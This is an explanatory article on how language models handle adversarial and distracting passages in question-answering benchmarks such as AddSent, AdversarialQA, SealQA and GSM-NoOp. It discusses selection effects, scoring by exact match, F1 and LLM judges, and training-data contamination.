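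Some of this advantage comes from how robustness is measured. Fine-tuning teaches a model SQuAD's conventions, such as where an answer should end, which raises its SQuAD score without helping much elsewhere. A zero-shot model lacks this boost, so the line predicts a lower score for it elsewhere, and it may rate as more robust mainly because it does worse on SQuAD.

It is also hard to know which data count as out-of-distribution for large language models. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two kinds of robustness, but the comparison depends on the assumption that the models' training data didn't resemble the out-of-distribution test sets.

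As models' SQuAD scores rose, their DROP scores rose slowly up to 70 F1 on SQuAD and much faster above it. This could be because DROP's questions are adversarial or because they require arithmetic.

### AdversarialQA as one distribution among several

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses AdversarialQA as an ordinary out-of-distribution dataset. Its benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks, each with one large dataset for training and three others for testing. For extractive question answering, models train on SQuAD and are tested on AdversarialQA, NewsQA (questions about CNN articles) and SearchQA (quiz questions with passages found by Google).

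Yuan and colleagues thought that earlier benchmarks were too easy because the test data were often very similar to the training data. They required a large and varied training set, and test sets that came from different sources and differed in meaning from the training set, as measured by a network that compares texts. Among the remaining candidate test sets, they preferred the one on which a trained model's performance dropped the most.

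They illustrate the rules with sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. A model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 89.3% on Yelp reviews, but only 47.4% on DynaSent, a dataset that includes sentences written to fool a model. The benchmark includes DynaSent but not Yelp. They list "adversarial" as a source of text, alongside "product", "movie" and "Twitter".

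For AdversarialQA this label is misleading, because its passages come from SQuAD and only the questions differ. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and lists BOSS, which includes AdversarialQA, among tests of "natural shifts encountered in the real world", but nobody would meet AdversarialQA's mix of questions in ordinary use.

Choosing the test with the largest drop also favours datasets with many wrong reference answers, since these errors will produce a large drop, and none of the three rules accounts for how well people do. The average loss on BOSS therefore does not show how much performance a model would lose in a typical change of source.

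The benchmark is more useful for comparing the datasets. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training length and the number of examples, and plotted each model's score on the training task against its score on the shifted data. On AdversarialQA, scores rose slowly and then faster after a turning point, as on DROP. But they found the same general pattern for question answering as a whole, including the two datasets that had no adversary, so the pattern is not specific to adversarial questions.

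As models improved on ordinary inference examples, their accuracy on Adversarial NLI first fell and then rose, probably because weak models first learn cues that the adversarial writers had made unreliable. However, all these scores were close to the 33% expected from guessing, so accuracy changed by only a few percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues also tried five established methods for improving robustness. Some helped slightly in particular cases, but none was significantly better overall than ordinary fine-tuning. No method's success on AdversarialQA carried over reliably to news articles and quiz questions.

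### Real edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps every version of its articles as editors rewrite them, so natural changes can also be paired with the original text. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with later Wikipedia versions of the same paragraphs. They revised the study as *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (2026).

Their program looks for a version of the article that contains the SQuAD passage word for word, then takes the same paragraph from the next version. It keeps the new paragraph if the reference answers to at least one question still occur in it. The questions and answers stay the same, so only the passage differs between the two tests, which is also the main advantage of AddSent.

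The edits barely lowered the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and fourteen similar models. Wu and colleagues report relative changes, so a fall from 90 to 89.1 F1 counts as 1%. No model lost more than 1% on SQuAD 1.1 or about 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0 overall. The largest loss was 3.06%, for one model on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 alone.

To find out why some edits caused errors, they compared 384 questions that at least one model got wrong only after the edit with 384 that every model got right both before and after. The kind of edit made no clear difference. Style corrections were the most common kind in both groups, and even vandalism sometimes helped a model. The location of the edit mattered more. Among the answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where every model stayed right, but in only 34.5% of cases where a model went wrong.

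One edit worked much like an AddSent distractor, because it accidentally introduced the same sort of near-match. The original paragraph listed well-known graduates of the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs. A later editor added several names, including a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs who had become chief executive of another firm. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had attended the university, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 answered Corzine with the original paragraph but named the former chief operating officer with the edited one.

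Wu and colleagues checked 210 altered passages on which a model had failed, and people could still answer correctly in 86% of cases. In 26 of the 29 cases that people got wrong, the passage did not contain an answer to the question, and people may well have got these wrong in the original version too.

### Large language models and the revised passages

In the 2025 version of the study, the researchers also revised the passages of AdversarialQA. They tested thirteen open language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer. The strength of the original adversary made little difference to the models' average losses, which were 11.0% on D(BiDAF), 12.7% on D(BERT) and 11.1% on D(RoBERTa).

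These losses cannot be fairly compared with the much smaller 1% loss on SQuAD, because the models are different and relative losses exaggerate the effect on a hard test. A five-point drop is a 5.6% loss for a model that started at 90, but an 11% loss for one that started at 45.

The figures may also be too high. The same table gives an average loss of 22.2% on DROP, but the losses are much smaller in the 2026 version. For one Gemma 2 model, the figure fell from 22.2% to 2.2%. The 2026 version doesn't include AdversarialQA, so the earlier AdversarialQA results still need to be repeated.

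The best-known figures from the study, losses of 4.4% to 28.3% for large language models, come from two test sets built by a program that searched for questions the BERT-like models got right with one version of a paragraph and wrong with the other. If the models failed more often on the older version, the program treated the newer one as the "original", so some of the edits run backwards in time. This is a sensible way to find difficult pairs, but it means that the test sets, like AdversarialQA, were selected for model failures and don't represent Wikipedia edits in general.

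The language models were not used in the search, so their losses show that the failures of smaller models carry over to them. The losses are modest in absolute terms. GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the set made from SQuAD 1.1, a net loss of 17 correct answers on 234 questions.

### Training on edits, real and artificial

Wu and colleagues added revised passages to the SQuAD training data and retrained six of the BERT-like models. These are the F1 scores of three of them on the difficult pairs from SQuAD 1.1:

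| Model | Original passages, before and after retraining | Revised passages, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 |

The gap between scores on original and revised passages shrank most for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, from 23 points to 12, but mostly because it did worse on the originals. RoBERTa-large got worse on both, although it and the other five models improved on the revised passages in the SQuAD 2.0 set.

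Even the real gains are hard to attribute to the new training data. The search had picked questions that these models got right on one version and wrong on the other. A model retrained without any new data would probably lose some points on the first version and gain some on the second, just as retrained copies of BERT did better than the original on D(BERT). A fair test would need to include such retrained models for comparison.

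The researchers also trained models on thirteen kinds of artificial change, such as swapped letters, deleted words and synonym substitutions. This helped with the real edits too, in some cases more than training on real edits did. Weaker models again gained the most. The result is encouraging for artificial tests in general, since the training examples contained no real edits. But all thirteen kinds alter letters or words rather than adding a distracting sentence, so the experiment does not show whether AddSent training would help in the same way.

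The prompts for the language models included two solved pairs of original and revised passages. OLMo's loss on the difficult pairs fell from 8.1% to 0.6%, but its score on the originals also fell, from 90.2% to 76.5%, which left less room for a loss. One Qwen2.5 model's loss nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 15.3%.

### How well adversarial scores predict natural ones

Across many different models, adversarial and natural scores rise together. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, SQuAD scores correlated at about 0.85 with AddSent scores (the square root of 0.73) and 0.94 with Amazon scores (the square root of 0.89). Even if AddSent and the Amazon reviews had nothing in common beyond what SQuAD measures, their scores would correlate at about 0.85 × 0.94 ≈ 0.8. A strong correlation between AddSent and Amazon scores therefore does not prove that resisting distractors helps a model read product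 reviews.

At least for models of that period, AddSent scores can do little to improve predictions of results on natural text when the models' SQuAD scores are already known. A straight line based on SQuAD scores accounts for 89% of the variation in scores on Amazon reviews, so adding AddSent scores could account for at most another 11%, and even less for *New York Times* or new Wikipedia articles.

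In the revision study, Wu and colleagues also ran a version of AddSent with the distractor at the start of the passage, which allows a more direct check. DeBERTa-large lost 11.5% and BERT-large 26.1% on this version, but they lost almost the same amount from real edits, 0.5% and 0.6%. Across all sixteen BERT-like models, the correlation between the two kinds of loss on SQuAD 1.1 is only about 0.2. This is weak evidence against a connection, because the losses from real edits are so small that chance could explain most of the differences between models. People also failed on many of this version's distractor examples.

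For AdversarialQA, the best evidence comes from changing the training data rather than comparing finished models. In a randomised experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT raised its scores on AdversarialQA but lowered its average on twelve other datasets, although the two usually rise together. An improvement on AdversarialQA is therefore a much better sign of general progress when it comes from better pretraining than when it comes from training on adversarial questions.

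A developer who wants to know how a model will handle product reviews should test it on product reviews. Adversarial scores are more relevant to text with many near-matches, such as long lists of similar people, dates or products. The Goldman Sachs paragraph shows that such text occurs naturally, but random samples of Wikipedia edits contain too little of it to affect an average score much.

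## Large language models on distracting and adversarial passages

A general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, takes the passage and the question in its prompt and writes an answer in its own words, without needing fine-tuning on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues found that models used this way do better on unfamiliar text than their SQuAD scores would suggest, but their study didn't include tests with distracting sentences.

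As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published AdversarialQA or AddSent scores for the strongest current models. The published scores come from older or smaller models. They aren't evidence that the newest models would fail, because each generation so far has done much better on these tests than the one before.

### Scores on the original tests

Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives results for Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on adversarial SQuAD and on Dynabench questions that people had written to fool other models. It describes the scores as "substantially lower" than on ordinary SQuAD, both before and after the training that turns the model into an assistant, but shows them only as points on a chart. The gap on the Dynabench questions may not come from distraction, since people wrote those questions to be hard.

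The newest AdversarialQA results, from September 2025, are in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025). They tested eight open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on questions from D(RoBERTa), without any solved examples, and counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer. The passages were edited versions of Wikipedia text, and these scores too appear only in charts.

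*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* reports what seems to be the highest AddSent score so far, an exact match of 89.89 from a small fine-tuned ELECTRA model. Test questions in the training data probably raised the score.

The nearest result for a large model from 2026 is on SQuAD 2.0, where about half of the test questions have no answer in the passage. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 of these questions. A program had optimised the prompt, which contained no solved examples and asked for an empty answer when the passage didn't support one. Claude scored 85.2 exact match and Gemini scored 86.7. Llama 3 8B scored 56.9 with the same instructions and 90.9 after fine-tuning on 87,000 SQuAD questions. More than half of that gain came from learning to leave the answer empty. Claude was still better at this, so Llama's lead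 over Claude comes entirely from the answerable questions. Llama matched the annotators' wording more often on those, but a model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to have become the better reader.

### Scoring answers in a model's own words

Exact match and F1 were designed for systems that copy a span from the passage, and they give a model a lower score for rephrasing. Sekharan and colleagues give an example from a passage about route planning. According to the passage, finding a short route through Germany's largest cities doesn't help with other problems, such as finding a round trip of at most 10 km through all the sites in Milan. The model has to give an example of a problem that finding the German route doesn't help with.

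Suppose a model answers "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan". This is correct, but it matches none of the three reference answers, so exact match is 0. F1 is only about 57. Without the "a", the model's answer has 13 words, eight of which also appear in the closest reference, which has 15 words, so precision is 8/13 and recall is 8/15.

A full-sentence answer can score even lower. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question is why a film director died and the reference answer is "stroke". The model wrote, "Anselmo Duarte died due to complications from a stroke." Only one of the eight counted words is in the reference, so F1 is 22. Under the 40-point rule used for AdversarialQA, this correct answer would have counted as a win for the question's writer.

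Ho and colleagues rescored the answers of eight open models on about 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. Two of the datasets, Quoref and DROP, contain questions that people wrote against a model. A second language model, the judge, saw the question, the passage, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. These are the results for two of the eight models, with Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge:

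| Dataset | Model | Exact match | F1 | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | Mixtral 8x7B | 13.9 | 31.1 | 81.2 |
| Quoref | Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0 | 76.9 | 89.7 |
| DROP | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1 | 8.8 | 60.6 |
| DROP | Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 50.8 | 83.3 |

The judge accepted three in five of Mixtral's answers on DROP, although the model's F1 was only 8.8. BiDAF, trained on SQuAD, had about the same F1 on part of DROP in 2020, so comparing the F1 scores alone would suggest that nothing had improved.

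Ho and colleagues labelled 1,288 answers themselves to check the judges. Qwen's verdicts had a correlation of 0.85 with their labels, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. The exact-match figure is probably too low, because the sample seems to leave out questions where Llama 3.1 70B's answer matched the reference word for word, and exact match is most reliable on those. None of the model's answers to the 161 sampled questions matched a reference exactly. This is very unlikely to be chance, since 61% of its Quoref answers and 34% of its DROP answers did.

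Judges also make mistakes, such as accepting answers that contain extra material. Asked what profession two people shared, a model answered, "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The judge accepted this, but the human annotator did not, because the reference answer was just "actor". For questions about jobs, the judge's correlation with human judgments was only 0.35. In an adversarial test, such a judge might also accept a response that names both the right answer and the distractor.

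Checking whether an answer contains a reference answer has the same weakness in principle, but it worked well in Wu and colleagues' Wikipedia-revision study. They read 468 answers from the study and found that the check was correct for 99.8% of those it accepted and 95.1% of those it rejected.

The scoring method can also change which model ranks first. Sekharan and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna in two ways to judge the answers that failed exact match. It compared their meaning with the reference answers, and it separately judged whether the passage supported them, seeing the passage and question but not the references.

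| Model | Exact match | Credit for matching a reference's meaning | Credit for support in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 91.7 | 98.0 |

Gemini leads by 1.5 points on exact match and trails by 1.1 when answers are scored by meaning. Neither gap is strong evidence of a difference in reading ability. A gap of a few points between a 2020 model and a 2026 model on AdversarialQA would be even weaker evidence unless somebody rescored both sets of answers the same way.

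### Exposure in training data

A model's training data may also include examples from these tests. Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, often uses existing datasets. Sanh, Webson and colleagues included all three parts of AdversarialQA when they trained T0, one of the first instruction-tuned models, in 2021. Google's Flan collection, which was used to train Flan-T5, later included T0's tasks.

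These collections use AdversarialQA's training questions, so the models may not have seen the test answers, but they have trained on the same kind of question. Training on these questions nearly doubled RoBERTa's F1 on D(RoBERTa), so this exposure matters a great deal when comparing T0 or Flan-T5 with a model that has never seen such questions. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders can't tell which comparisons with those models are fair.

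AddSent reuses questions from SQuAD's public development set, which a model may have seen in training. Meta's researchers looked for SQuAD in Llama 3's pretraining text by searching for shared runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words). A loose criterion flagged many questions, but Llama did no better on those than on the rest. Exposure is also a poor explanation for low AddSent scores, because the distractor does not change the correct answer, and a model that had memorised that answer should have an advantage.

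Models may do better on familiar passages even when the questions are new. In the study of context drift, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro measured how closely each edited passage resembled the Wikipedia text on the same subject in a model's training data, on a scale up to 1. Across six datasets, including D(RoBERTa), the models' accuracy fell by an average of about 6.6 points for each 0.1 drop in resemblance. People's accuracy did not fall consistently on the four datasets where the researchers tested it.

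This result depends partly on which questions the researchers kept. They first removed every question that the model could answer without the passage, to be sure that it had to read. For yes/no questions, this leaves only those the model had guessed wrong, so a model that ignores the passage and repeats its guess scores zero, not 50%. On one set of yes/no questions, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy fell from 71.1% on the most familiar passages to 12.5% on the least familiar. The lower score is far below chance, which suggests that the model went back to its first guess when the text looked strange. However, few passages fall in the least familiar band, and 12.5% could be as little as one right answer in eight.

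### Distractors in arithmetic, long documents and web searches

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended Jia and Liang's idea beyond reading comprehension in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset, and accuracy fell sharply. It recovered somewhat when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which BiDAF could not have followed.

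The GSM-NoOp test, from *GSM-Symbolic* by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), adds a clause to maths word problems that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by about 17 for o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested.

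A pupil might subtract the five kiwis too, because school problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed. AddSent was also tested on people, but GSM-NoOp has no human score to compare with the models' scores. The results also date from 2024. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, and their current scores on GSM-NoOp could be close to perfect.

Llama 3's accuracy also fell substantially on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Some alterations add distractors, but others change the numbers or wording, so the overall drop doesn't isolate the effect of distractors.

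Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, stayed closer to the 2017 design. They took questions that require several steps of reasoning and added whole paragraphs that seem to lead to a different answer. Every model they tested scored lower on F1 and exact match, whatever the style of prompt. GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points with four such paragraphs, although it had helped to produce them. F1 is less of a problem here than in comparisons across years, because the same model answers in much the same style with and without the extra paragraphs.

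Web searches produce distractors without anyone having to write them for the test. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 factual questions for which a search engine returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. Adding search results to the prompt lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, from 22.4% to 11.0%. Accuracy fell most on questions whose answers never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%, and rose slightly on questions whose answers change within a year. Apparently, DeepSeek-R1 could already recall many of the older facts, but the pages led it to answer incorrectly.

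In another version of the test, the prompt contains one useful document among 12, 20 or 30 that look relevant but don't help. When the useful document came first, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of the questions correctly with 12 unhelpful documents and 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. The position of the useful document made little difference. Some of the difficulty doesn't come from distractors, since the larger GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained just the useful document.

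### SealQA and a score of zero

Seal-0, the hardest part of SealQA, contains 111 of these questions. Pham and colleagues tried each question on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the small versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout, with and without web access. They revised the questions as they went, and kept a question only if every model failed it in all of 10 to 15 attempts.

The selection rule therefore guarantees GPT-4.1's score of zero, so the score is not a finding about the model. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the chance that it fails 12 times in a row is about 1 in 4,000, so almost no such question is included. Even a question that it answers correctly one time in ten has only a 28% chance of being included (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

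The questions that missed the cut show how much this matters. The full set of 254 questions, Seal-Hard, includes Seal-0 and 143 others. The scores on the two sets give the score on those 143:

| Model, with web search | Seal-0 (111 questions) | The other 143 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 36% |
| o3 | 14.4% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 80% |

GPT-4.1 gets more than a third of the other questions right, although the same people wrote them with the same aim. The later models' scores on Seal-0 are more informative because those models were not used to select the questions. The selection still lowers their scores somewhat if OpenAI's models tend to make the same mistakes, as BERT's retrained copies did on D(BERT).

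GPT-5's 43.2% is also the highest figure in the *SealQA* abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the questions had appeared online, where a model with web access could have found them. No scores for the leading models of late 2026 seem to be available.

Pham and colleagues report that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. At low, medium and high effort, o3 correctly answered 13 (11.7%), 19 (17.1%) and 16 (14.4%) of the 111 questions, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

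People also found the questions hard. Five researchers who hadn't written them tried 50 questions from Seal-Hard, with a search engine and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%. The best model in that comparison, o3, scored 28.0%. GPT-5 later scored 63.8% on all 254 questions, close to the best person's score on the smaller sample. By the reasoning behind AdvScore, questions that skilled models answer as well as skilled people are no longer adversarial, even if GPT-4.1 does badly on them.

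### Which of the 2017 findings still hold

The central finding of 2017 was that models couldn't distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only resembles an answer. Some current models probably can in short passages. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 test almost the same ability, because each passage contains a plausible wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly declined to answer 91.5% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 88.7%. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B declined only 49%.

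Many of the answers still counted as errors may be correct. The judge in the same study accepted about 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to supposedly unanswerable questions. For Claude, that is 385 answers, or 7.7% of all the unanswerable questions. That share is close to the 7% found to be answerable in the 2018 sample by Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, which suggests that Claude was mostly answering questions wrongly labelled unanswerable. But a judge can wrongly accept the same near-match as the model it is judging, and Sekharan and colleagues didn't have people check its verdicts.

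Llama 3's results are more mixed. On PAWS, which tests whether two sentences with nearly the same words also have the same meaning, it did about as well as on ordinary paraphrases. Earlier models had failed badly on such pairs. But the same Llama models lost points on adversarial SQuAD. Models seem better at distinguishing similar sentences when asked to compare them than when looking for an answer.

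Relevant-looking text still does more harm than its content justifies, at least for models up to 2025 and when there is a lot of it. The evidence comes from added paragraphs and search results, which are much harder to recognise as distractions than Jia and Liang's sentence about Jeff Dean. Jia and Liang also found that examples made for one model fool others. The same was true of Seal-0, where Llama 3.1 70B scored zero although it was not one of the models used to select the questions, but it also got only 6.3% of Seal-Hard right.

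Other findings have not been retested on large language models. Repeating AddAny's search for distracting strings of unrelated words requires the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which companies often don't provide. No one has shown whether a large model trained to resist one kind of distractor fails when the distractor appears elsewhere in the passage, as BiDAF did on AddSentMod.

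AddOneSent would be easy to run on a current model because it needs only the model's answers. The model could answer each question with and without the added sentence, and a person could check the answers that match no reference answer. This would give the first direct comparison between a current model's drop in score and the 3.4 points that people lost in 2017.
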